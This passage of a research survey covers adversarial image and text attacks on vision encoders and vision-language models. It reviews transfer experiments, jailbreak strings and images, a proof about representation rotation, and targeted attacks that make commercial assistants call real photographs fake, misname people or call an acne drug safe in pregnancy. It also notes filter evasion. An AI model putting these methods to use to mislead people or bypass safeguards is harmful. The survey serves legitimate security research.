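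| Attack on iBOT | MSN accuracy (%) | MAE accuracy (%) | DINOv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD with momentum | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

By Huang and colleagues' measure, attacks crafted on iBOT have a success rate on DINOv2 of about 6% with PGD and 57% with SIA, for the same amount of distortion. Testing only PGD would have suggested that attacks on iBOT barely transfer to DINOv2. The likely reason for the gap is that plain PGD exploits details specific to the surrogate, whereas SIA's perturbations have to work under many transformations and so rely more on patterns that other encoders share. Using several surrogates has a similar effect, since the perturbation has to work on all of them.

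X-Transfer also has the advantage of a larger perturbation limit, 12/255, which permits changes 1.5 times as large as those in the tests on detectors and vision-language models. If it moved every value by the full 12 levels, the typical change would be almost five times the one at 40 dB in Pulfer and colleagues' main experiments.

The effect of shared training data and objectives is harder to assess. Li and colleagues' experiments with small networks suggested that perturbations should transfer better between encoders trained by the same method. X-Transfer's success among image-text encoders fits this, as does the failure of attacks on CLIP to transfer to DINOv2. But attacks on iBOT did more damage to MAE than to DINOv2, even though iBOT's training method is much closer to DINOv2's. Training data may explain that result, because iBOT, MSN and MAE were all trained on ImageNet, while DINOv2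 was trained on a larger curated collection. Transfer between CLIP and Swin doesn't fully fit the pattern either, since Swin was trained on labels rather than captions. Both kinds of training reward recognising things that people name, which may make these two encoders more similar to each other than to DINOv2.

Universality seems unlikely to explain why X-Transfer did well. A universal perturbation is harder to make effective than one computed for a single image, because the attacker cannot adapt it to each photograph. Relying less on the details of any one image may offset this disadvantage. None of these studies varied universality alone, so its effect remains unclear.

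Differences between the targets must also play a part, because attacks worked three times as often from DINOv2 to CLIP as from CLIP to DINOv2. Poor gradient alignment alone can't explain this, since the angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever of them is the surrogate. The other factors that Demontis and colleagues identified can differ by direction. DINOv2 was the harder target even with full access, when PGD succeeded on 62% of images, compared with 100% for CLIP and Swin. *Backbone is All You Need* attributes this to a smoother loss and to design features that suppress extreme values in the attention maps, but does not test either idea. Pulfer and colleagues reduced DINOv2's accuracy almost to zero with a smaller typical change, so it is not hard to attack in general. Its resistance in *Backbone is All You Need* may depend on the task or on the attack, which ran for only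 14 steps.

How effective these attacks appear depends on how success is measured. For the DINOv2 detector of generated images, the 8% to 10% counts only images whose classification changed from right to wrong. Another measure is the chance that the detector rates a random fake image as more suspicious than a random real one, which is 50% for guessing. The same attacks lowered this chance from 83% to between 60% and 65%, removing more than half of the detector's advantage over guessing even though few of its answers changed. X-Transfer's measure tends to give higher figures. If an encoder classifies ten kinds of object with 90% accuracy, reducing it to random guessing counts as a success rate of 89%, although one answer in ten is still right.

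The high rates for X-Transfer therefore apply to image-text encoders and fairly large perturbations. None of its nine target encoders was self-supervised, and no one has yet tried the large pools of surrogates on DINOv2. The low rates come mostly from attacks with one surrogate, so they don't reliably indicate what a better-equipped attacker could do.

Almost all of these results also concern untargeted attacks. The seller who wants a cheap watch to pass for a particular expensive one needs a targeted attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites large-scale experiments on image classifiers in which untargeted attacks transferred easily but targeted ones rarely produced the chosen label on the new model. Huang and colleagues also made targeted universal perturbations, and they show examples in which a vision-language model's answer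 moves towards the attacker's text. An attacker also can't learn much about any single image from an average success rate. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial image would fool an unseen model. This uncertainty matters much more to an attacker who has only one chance than to one who can upload hundreds of pictures.

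## Experiments and proofs comparing image and text attacks

A transfer attack starts with finding an input that works on the surrogate model. This is easy for images, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the input will also work on the target model. For text, the difficulty of finding such an input held attackers back until 2023.

### Searching pixels and searching tokens

Image perturbations are much easier to search than text additions, even though there are far more of them. An attacker who can add 20 tokens to a prompt, from a vocabulary of 50,000, has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible additions. The usual perturbation budget of 8/255 permits about 10^185,000 versions of a single 224 by 224 image. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of either set, but with images the attacker can follow the gradient.

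The gradient reliably predicts the effect of small changes only. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the loss for a chosen output, and changing one input number by z changes that loss by z² − z. The slope at z = 0 is −1, so it predicts that a step of 0.01 will lower the loss by 0.01, which is close to the true fall of 0.0099. If the number is a pixel value, the attacker can take this step, recompute the gradient and repeat. If it is one coordinate of a token's vector, the attacker has to switch to a different token. If the nearest token is at z = 3, the slope predicts a fall of 3, but the loss rises by 9 − 3 = 6. Pixel values in an image file are also discrete, but neighbouring values are close enough for the slope to remain a good approximation.

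A text attacker can use the gradient to estimate roughly which token swaps might help, but has to run the model on each candidate to see whether it works. A 20-token text has about a million variants that differ from it by one token. With an image, one backward pass gives the direction in which to change every pixel value.

Token swaps are also easier to notice than changes to an image. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) describes attacks on systems that match pictures with captions. The attacks changed the pictures imperceptibly, but their word replacements in the captions were more noticeable.

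### Text attacks that missed known solutions

A weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the two leading text attacks of the time, allowing each up to 30 tokens to make a chatbot use abusive language. On Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid such output, neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. This could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks failed to find inputs that would have worked.

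Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks on puzzles known to have solutions. To build the puzzles, they took short pieces of text, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded which next tokens GPT-2, an older language model, produced. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", the likely next token is a closing bracket. The attacks had to find an opening that produced the rare token, and the brute-force search had already proved that one existed. They solved 11.1% and 3.1% of the puzzles. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

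The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 for the puzzles, because brute force takes a lot of compute on larger models, but they expected the attacks to do no better on harder targets.

Carlini and colleagues then pursued the same goal with images. They ran PGD end to end through four open vision-language models, starting from random noise, and succeeded every time. The changes that worked on LLaVA were, on average, between a fifth and a third as large as those the other models required. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, which is more than these averages suggest. Since a language model would misbehave when it received the right vectors from an image, they conjectured that a better search could find text with the same effect.

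However, the comparison between image and text was uneven. The text attacker had 30 tokens, while the image attacker had an entire picture and could change it almost without limit. The image attacker's success could have come from the better search method, the greater freedom, or both.

### How much control each bit gives

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, helps to separate these two advantages. Fort attacked text-only language models by changing the vectors they look up for the first tokens of a prompt. The aim was to force the model to continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence that the attack could force half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of vectors under the attacker's control, a:

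$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The multiplier κ was about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and about 120 for one with 1.4 billion, so changing a single vector in the larger model could control more than a hundred output tokens. Replacing tokens was much less effective. On the smaller model, Fort had to control about eight input tokens to force one output token, even though the search tried the whole vocabulary at each position in turn.

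Most of this difference disappears when the attacker's freedom is counted in bits. In the smaller model, a vector consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. A token is one choice from about 50,000, which is 15.6 bits. Fort defines attack resistance, χ, as the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one output bit. With d numbers per vector, p bits per number and a vocabulary of size V, this is

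$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V} = \frac{512 \times 16}{24.2 \times 15.6} \approx 21.7$$

χ was 8.3 for token replacement, so each bit of a token gave the attacker about 2.6 times as much control as each bit of a vector. The attack on vectors was still stronger overall because each vector had about 525 times as many bits as a token. Fort concludes that tokenization is a powerful defence because it leaves the attacker so few bits.

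The same count applies to the text and image at the start of this section. Specifying twenty tokens takes about 312 bits, and specifying an image within 8/255 of the original takes about 615,000, roughly 2,000 times as many. On this view, the huge number of permitted images helps the attacker, provided the attacker can use the gradient to search them.

Fort's figures don't carry over directly to images, though. The experiments didn't limit the size of the changes to the vectors, and an image attacker can change a language model's vectors only through the encoder and connector, which may be unable to produce the vectors the attacker wants. The largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters. Attack resistance also varied between model families. It ranged from 15 to 25 in the five Pythia models but was 49 in Microsoft's Phi-1.

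### Text attacks that transfer and images that do not

Stronger text attacks soon supported the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues. Zou and colleagues (2023) computed text strings on open models that also overrode the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, as recounted in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). Developers can therefore no longer assume that the difficulty of searching text will protect a model. How widely such strings work is disputed, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024). Success rates are also hard to compare. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older image problems.

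Images looked even more promising for attackers. Attackers with full access to a vision-language model could already control it through images, and perturbations that fooled one image classifier often fooled others. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore computed images that were each meant to make a model comply with many different harmful requests it would normally refuse. They tested more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they had built themselves, and used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how harmful and useful the answers were.

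Every image worked on the model for which they had computed it, within 500 gradient steps. The table shows what happened on other models.

| Models attacked | Target model | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any independently built model | Almost none |
| Eight varied models together | Any model outside the eight | None |
| One | Same starting weights, extra training data | Partial: score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against 87.5% on the attacked model |
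| One, after one pass through its training data | The same model after three passes | Slight: about 40%, against 30% without an attack |
| One, with connector and language model trained together | Same starting parts, but connector trained alone first | None |
| Eight close relatives of the target | The target | Close to the maximum, except when its developers had first trained the connector alone |

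Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference to whether attacks transferred to independently built models. This is surprising because attacks on a public encoder usually damage systems that reuse it with few changes. Training only the connector between the vision encoder and the language model first was enough to prevent transfer, even from eight closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how a model passes image features to its language model plays a critical role in transfer.

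They also suggest that images offer too much freedom. Overriding eight models at once took no more steps than overriding one, so the attack may not have needed to find anything that a ninth model would share. A short text leaves fewer options, so one that works may have to rely on something more general. If so, the freedom that makes image attacks easy to find also makes them specific to the models attacked. But this can't be the whole explanation, because X-Transfer, the attack on CLIP encoders, also had an enormous number of permitted images to choose from, yet it transferred well and improved as its pool of surrogates grew.

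Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images of this kind are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. But they question one earlier report of success. When they gave LLaVA the prompt from a published example without the image, it gave almost the same answer as with the image. The earlier study had counted any reply as a success, even nonsense, unless it started with a standard refusal phrase.

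### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a mathematical explanation. They distinguish between changing a network's input and changing its internal representation of that input. Their proof starts with a simple network,

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

where φ turns an input x into H numbers, the representation, and w is a list of weights that combines them into one output. A second network stores the same information in a different orientation:

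$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

The matrix Q can be any invertible one, but the case that matters here is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The two uses of Q cancel out:

$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot Q Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The networks therefore give the same output for every input, although their internal numbers differ. Because of this difference, making the same change to the internal numbers of each network can produce different outputs.

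Both networks compute the same function, so they give the same output at x + δ for every input x and perturbation δ. An attack that adds δ to the input therefore harms both equally.

Changing the representation is like moving up the page. If the attacker adds a vector ρ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w·ρ and the second's by w·(Qρ). For a given length, the most effective ρ against the first network points in the same direction as w. The share of the effect that carries over to the second network is then the transfer ratio:

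$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. Suppose the representation has only two numbers and w = (1, 0), so the output is the first number. Adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the first network's output by 1. If Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, the second network's output depends only on the second number in its representation, so the same addition has no effect. If Q is a rotation by 60 degrees, the addition raises the second network's output by 0.5. If Q is a rotation by 180 degrees, the addition lowers that output by 1, which is the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

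With many dimensions, a random rotation almost always gives an angle close to 90 degrees. R then behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in H dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its mean is zero. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/H, which is the variance of R. Gupta and colleagues also give its typical size and a limit on the chance of a large value:

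$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr\left(|R| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

For H = 768, the width of the medium-sized DINOv2 model, the average absolute ratio is √(2/2,413), or about 0.029. The second network's output typically moves about 3% as much as the first's, and half the time it moves in the wrong direction. The probability of a ratio of 0.2 or more, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−15.34), or about 4.4 in ten million. The contributions cancel as they did in the linear argument, where changes with random signs had almost no effect.

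### Tests on trained networks

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether the distinction still holds after ordinary training. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They then computed universal perturbations to push images of one class towards another, applying them either to the pixels or to the values at one internal layer.

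Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones attacked, or slightly worse. Perturbations to internal values worked on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others. Those at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer. Attacking up to seven classifiers together didn't appear to affect transfer. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about eight times the usual 8/255, so these results don't show that faint perturbations would transfer as well.

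Gupta and colleagues tested the language-model equivalent of changing internal values by placing 80 computed vectors, which need not match any words, before the prompt. They divided eight models into three groups by vector length, so that they could insert the same vectors into every model in a group. The vectors could override the model they were computed for, but overwhelmingly failed on the others. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues report that text computed by Zou and colleagues on Vicuna raised the rate of harmful answers by about 24% on four commercial models.

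The theory also predicts that changes to internal values should transfer when two models use similarly oriented representations. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 closely related models. Vectors computed on one often worked just as well on another. The average cosine similarity between the internal representations of any two of these models was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. This similarity may also help explain why perturbations computed on a public encoder still worked after LoRA fine-tuning, which makes only small corrections to the weights.

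A second measure, CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among many inputs and ignores rotation. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99, despite having almost no cosine similarity. This resembles the case in the proof, where two networks organise information alike but orient it differently. Gupta and colleagues note that some researchers expect representations to converge as models grow, which could help attacks on internal values transfer between models. But if models converge only in the structure that CKA measures, and not in orientation, the proof gives no reason to expect better transfer.

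The researchers then computed text strings on the vision-language models where images had failed to transfer, using two models at a time, and tested the strings without any image on 14 others. Even for a single string, success ranged from 0% to 100% across the new models. Strings seemed to transfer better between models that shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

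In another test, Gupta and colleagues skipped the vision encoder and connector and changed the image's vectors just before they entered the language model, and these changes transferred. Presumably the models in this test used the same language model or close relatives, because vectors computed for one independent language model had failed on others. They also found that no two vision-language models had similar image representations just after the connector. They therefore blame the connector for the failure of image attacks to transfer.

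### Changing perception and overriding behaviour

The proof is difficult to apply to images because pixels are an input to a vision-language model, just as text is, so a pixel perturbation should transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating text as the model's real input and an image as something closer to a change in its internal values. The proof doesn't establish this analogy. In the proof, the attacker adds the same vector inside both networks, whereas an attacker who alters a photograph gives both models the same pixels, and each model computes its own vectors from them.

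The analogy also doesn't explain why images that change what a model perceives can transfer between models, as X-Transfer's did to vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks aim to deceive an observer, report that perturbations computed on public CLIP models transfer reliably to commercial assistants. If every image perturbation behaved like a change to internal values, these attacks should have failed to transfer too.

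Shared encoder features offer a plausible way to reconcile the results. Suppose two assistants use the same encoder f but different connectors, c₁ and c₂. A seller perturbs a photograph x of a cheap watch until its embedding is close to that of a real photograph x′ of an expensive one:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_1(f(x+\delta)) \approx c_1(f(x')) \;\text{ and }\; c_2(f(x+\delta)) \approx c_2(f(x'))$$

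Both assistants should then describe the expensive watch, provided the embeddings are close enough. Each connector only has to translate the embedding of an ordinary photograph correctly, as its developers trained it to do, so the two connectors don't have to produce similar vectors.

An image meant to override behaviour has to make the first connector produce vectors that push the language model out of its normal behaviour. Probably no ordinary photograph produces such vectors, and nothing in training requires the second connector to respond to that image in the same way. This would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues saw no benefit from sharing an encoder, even though sharing one should help an attacker who only wants to change what the model perceives. This explanation also fits *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), in which perturbing images to match a target's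 embedding changed the descriptions that several open models wrote.

However, shared features don't guarantee that an attack will transfer. Attacks computed on CLIP failed on most images against LLaVA, even though LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder. When the encoders differ, transfer also requires them to have learned similar features, which is much less certain for a pair such as CLIP and DINOv2.

The distinction between perception and behaviour is also not absolute. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) later computed a single attack image on one open model. Together with altered prompts, the image raised the average rate of harmful answers from 6% to 52% on five other open models in one benchmark, and from 20% to 32% on three commercial ones. The earlier failures therefore reflected the methods available at the time as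 well as differences between the models. Cui and colleagues attribute such failures to attacks that fit the model used to compute the image too closely, and to a loss that changes too abruptly for the search to find general solutions. *FORCE* (2025) similarly finds that failed attacks rely on features specific to one model's early layers, and that even slight changes to those features stop the attack from working.

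These explanations are compatible with a mismatch between connectors, but they imply that a better search can partly overcome it. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tried perception attacks on the same models under the same conditions, so their results don't show how much depends on the attacker's goal. Gupta and colleagues list other differences between their work and studies that reported successful transfer, and say it is unclear which matters most. Some of those studies used images with recognisable content, some sought any toxic output instead of compliance with a request, and some aimed at one particular answer instead of an image that works with many prompts.

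Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that their mathematical model is too simple to represent real networks, that their attacks on language models gave unstable results, and that neither similarity measure is proven to predict transfer. Their vision-language experiments covered only models with a separate encoder and connector, but they say that most of the largest commercial models process images and text together from the start. Rando and colleagues (2024) found that images designed to override a model's behaviour transferred poorly between Chameleon models, which also process images and text together. Mismatched connectors can't explain that result, so Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models' internal representations of images must differ as well.

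## Tests on commercial AI systems

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an attacker has to compute an image on public encoders and hope it transfers. Because images meant to override a model's behaviour transfer poorly, most tests of commercial systems try to make the model misidentify what an image shows. Nearly all of these attacks are targeted, which makes them harder than the untargeted attacks in most of the transfer experiments.

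### How the tests work

Researchers choose a source image x, which people will see, and a target image, which the model should perceive instead. They then search for a perturbation δ that brings the source's embedding close to the target's on several public encoders f₁ to f_k at once:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\left(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

Researchers then submit the altered image to a commercial model with an ordinary prompt, such as a request to describe it. The attack succeeds if the answer fits the target. They can try the same image on several companies' models.

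Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich used a simple version of this attack to establish a lower bound on what an attacker can do. They ran plain PGD on a set of public CLIP encoders for 15,000 steps with a budget of 8/255. They randomly altered the image at each step so that the perturbation would not depend on exact pixel positions. Since CLIP also embeds text, the target could be a phrase.

### False verdicts on photographs and faces

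In one test, Zhang and colleagues chose eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Japan's surrender in 1945. They moved each photograph's embedding towards that of the words "fake news". They then asked six models to verify the photographs, repeating each query five times, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers.

In a second test, they made nine perturbed copies of each photograph of ten public figures, each copy meant to make a model mistake the person for a different one of the other nine. This gave 90 images. They asked four models to name the person in each image. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people in pictures.

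| Model | Photographs called fake (%) | Chosen identity named (%) | True identity missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | excluded | excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | excluded | excluded |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2 | 84.4 |

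Each figure for the historical photographs comes from only 40 answers, so Claude's 37.5% is 15 wrong answers. Still, seven of the eight photographs fooled every model at least once. Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't give a rate for unaltered photographs or for photographs with random noise of the same strength. Those rates would help because the altered files really have been manipulated, and a model might call a picture fake because it detected the noise. The identity test avoids this problem, since noise alone would not lead a model to name one particular wrong person.

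Hiding an identity (an untargeted attack) was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one (a targeted attack). Swaps between people of the same gender worked better than swaps between men and women, although ten people are too few to establish a general pattern.

A 22% success rate understates the danger if the attacker can try again. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can check their images through a developer interface or a private social media account before posting them. If attempts were independent, ten would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Attempts with similar pictures are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance is probably lower. But by testing privately, attackers can largely avoid having to predict whether a given image will transfer.

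### Honest answers about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as laundering a falsehood through the model's authority. In one example, the source was a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, and the target was a prenatal supplement. Five of six models said in all five trials that the medicine was safe during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning. The other models' answer would have been reasonable for the supplement, so training them to be more honest or more careful about medical advice would not have helped. People are also more likely to believe a wrong answer if the model has a reputation for careful ones.

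Rules about what a model may discuss can still limit the damage, but not consistently. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news story about a drug arrest so that its subject would look like Elon Musk. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name anyone, while Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk every time. When the researchers similarly altered a report of a South Korean actor's death, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also named Musk in every trial, even though the article gave the actor's name.

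A reverse image search may not correct the error either. Google's image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. It presumably compares embeddings too, so it can make the same mistake as the assistant.

When shown an original portrait and its altered copy side by side, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT said that the pictures showed different people. Zhang and colleagues then asked which picture someone had manipulated, and all the models correctly chose the altered one because of its visible noise. They had not taken this noise into account when comparing the faces.

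The same kind of perturbation also got prohibited images past several commercial content filters. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, and offered to delay publication for two months, but received no reply.

### Stronger attacks on newer models

The ETH Zurich researchers selected their test images by hand. Other researchers use random pairs of images and compete to raise the success rate. The best-known early method of this kind, M-Attack (2025), matches random crops of the altered image to the target instead of always comparing whole images. The title of the M-Attack paper reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

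In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared a new method, IAU-FOA, with M-Attack and six others. (MLLMs, or multimodal large language models, include the vision-language models discussed here.) They used 1,000 pairs of source and target images, a budget of 16/255 and five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered image and the target image. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success.

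The table shows success rates for three of the six models in the main test, the average for all six, and the average for five newer models tested in August 2026.

| Attack | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Average, six models (%) | Average, five newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | not tested |
| AnyAttack | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | not tested |
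| AdvDiffVLM | 11.6 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 15.9 | not tested |
| M-Attack | 28.5 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 34.8 | not tested |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0 | 58.1 | 34.0 | 39.7 | not tested |
| M-Attack-v2 | 45.4 | 72.3 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| MPCAttack | 45.3 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 45.2 |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 66.7 |

The near-zero rates for COA and AnyAttack are an informal control. They show that descriptions of two unrelated pictures very rarely score 0.5 or higher by chance, so the high rates for the later attacks are not due to chance.

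IAU-FOA extends FOA-Attack, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Matching only the embeddings of whole images can lose detail, so both methods also compare parts of the two images. IAU-FOA groups the patch tokens of each image into ten clusters and gives each pair of clusters a weight P_ab, which is large when the clusters are similar. For each surrogate, it minimises

$$\left[1 - \cos\left(\text{whole images}\right)\right] + 2\sum_{a,b} P_{ab}\left(1 - S_{ab}\right)$$

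where S_ab is the cosine similarity between cluster a of the altered image and cluster b of the target. Suppose each image has two clusters. The first cluster of the altered image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 with the target's two clusters, and the second has 0.3 and 0.8. If all four pairs had equal weight, the sum would be 0.45, and much of the attack's effort would go into forcing unlike parts to match. Putting half the weight on each of the two good matches gives 0.15, and the attack can concentrate on strengthening them. IAU-FOA also lets clusters with no good counterpart carry less weight.

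The method computes the perturbation on copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. In a test with 100 pairs, leaving out these variations lowered the average success rate on the six models from 85.5% to 67.5%, and leaving out the comparison of parts lowered it to 69.2%. Jia and colleagues prove that matching similar parts can help on an unseen model, but only if its gradients favour the same matches as the surrogate's. Outsiders cannot check this condition on a closed model, so the evidence that the method works on such models comes from experiments.

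These success rates are much higher than those in most of the transfer experiments on open models. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, for example, existing attacks computed mostly on a single CLIP encoder caused wrong captions for at most 32% of images on Qwen2.5-VL. IAU-FOA, which used twice the budget and five surrogates of different kinds, produced a chosen subject for 82% of images on a version of that model.

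In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of varied surrogates directly. They added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to M-Attack's original three CLIP encoders, and the attack's average success rate on six open models rose from 56% to 68%. The largest gain, 23 percentage points, was on InternVL3-78B, a larger model from the same family as InternVL3-1B. But another InternVL model gained the least of the six, so a shared model family can't explain the whole improvement.

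PRAF-Attack starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail in stages. It also matches features from the encoders' middle layers, choosing layers whose gradients point in a similar direction to the whole ensemble's. In a test with 100 pairs, leaving out the middle layers lowered its success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. Computing each image took under two minutes on one data-centre GPU.

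Newer commercial models have not become consistently harder to attack. M-Attack succeeded on 68.1% of pairs against GPT-4o but 23.0% against GPT-5.4, and PRAF-Attack then raised the rate on GPT-5.4 to 60.8%. IAU-FOA succeeded somewhat less often on the three GPT-5.6 variants (56% to 61%) than on GPT-5.5. It also succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 (75.6%) than on Claude Opus 4.8, but slightly more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Changing a model's encoder or training may therefore defeat existing attacks without making the model robust to new ones.

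### How the definition of success changes the results

A score of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard. GPT-4o's instructions assign scores from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details". If the target shows a brown horse grazing in a field, a description of a horse race might pass. Scores of 0.8 to 0.9 require the same subject and closely related descriptions, and 1.0 requires descriptions nearly identical in meaning.

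Wang and colleagues applied stricter thresholds to the same PRAF-Attack results. The last column averages the rates for the six commercial models they tested.

| Score required | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 (%) | Claude 4.7 (%) | Average, six models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 76.5 | 75.1 |
| 0.6 | 81.4 | 40.8 | 50.5 | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.7 | 73.7 | 31.8 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
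| 0.8 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 30.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The same images give an average success rate of 75% or 10%, depending on the threshold. The 10% figure probably understates the attack's success, since a model might describe the same unaltered picture twice and produce descriptions with a similarity below 0.9. The right threshold also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker passing off a cheap watch as an expensive one may need only a description of some luxury watch, whereas one impersonating a particular person needs an exact match.

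Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used a looser threshold in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, counting a score of 0.3 as success. Their method, VISTA, covers parts of the source image, asks a vision-language model about what remains, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that change the answers most when covered. One version queries an open model, and the other queries the commercial target, typically 121 times per image. The second version succeeded on 97% of 100 pairs for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a threshold of 0.5, these rates fell to 69%, 59% and 31%, so the 97% can't be compared directly with the 75% for IAU-FOA.

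### Judges, samples and repeated baselines

Most of these figures come from using one AI model to judge another's answers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge against three people, who rated 300 answers without knowing its verdicts. The raters' majority verdict matched the judge's on 93.7% of answers. The overall attack success rate was 77.7% according to the raters and 79.3% according to the judge.

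On Claude Sonnet 4.6, human raters judged 62% of the attacks successful, close to the automated 64% for the same images. This supports automated judging at a threshold of 0.3, but doesn't validate the scores at higher thresholds. Since more than half of the other version's successes on that model scored below 0.5, the raters probably accepted many answers that Jia and colleagues would have counted as failures. The check shows that people saw the target's content in the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions were faithful.

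Results also depend on which images are used. In Jia and colleagues' tests with 100 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the same six models where it averaged 75.0% with 1,000 pairs. The smaller sample was probably just easier, since M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also did about ten points better on it. That makes it less likely that the gap arose because Jia and colleagues had tuned IAU-FOA's settings on a 100-pair sample. Differences of a few points between methods tested on 100 pairs mean little. For example, questioning Claude itself raised VISTA's success rate from 64% to 70%, but the 95% confidence intervals were 54–73% and 60–78%.

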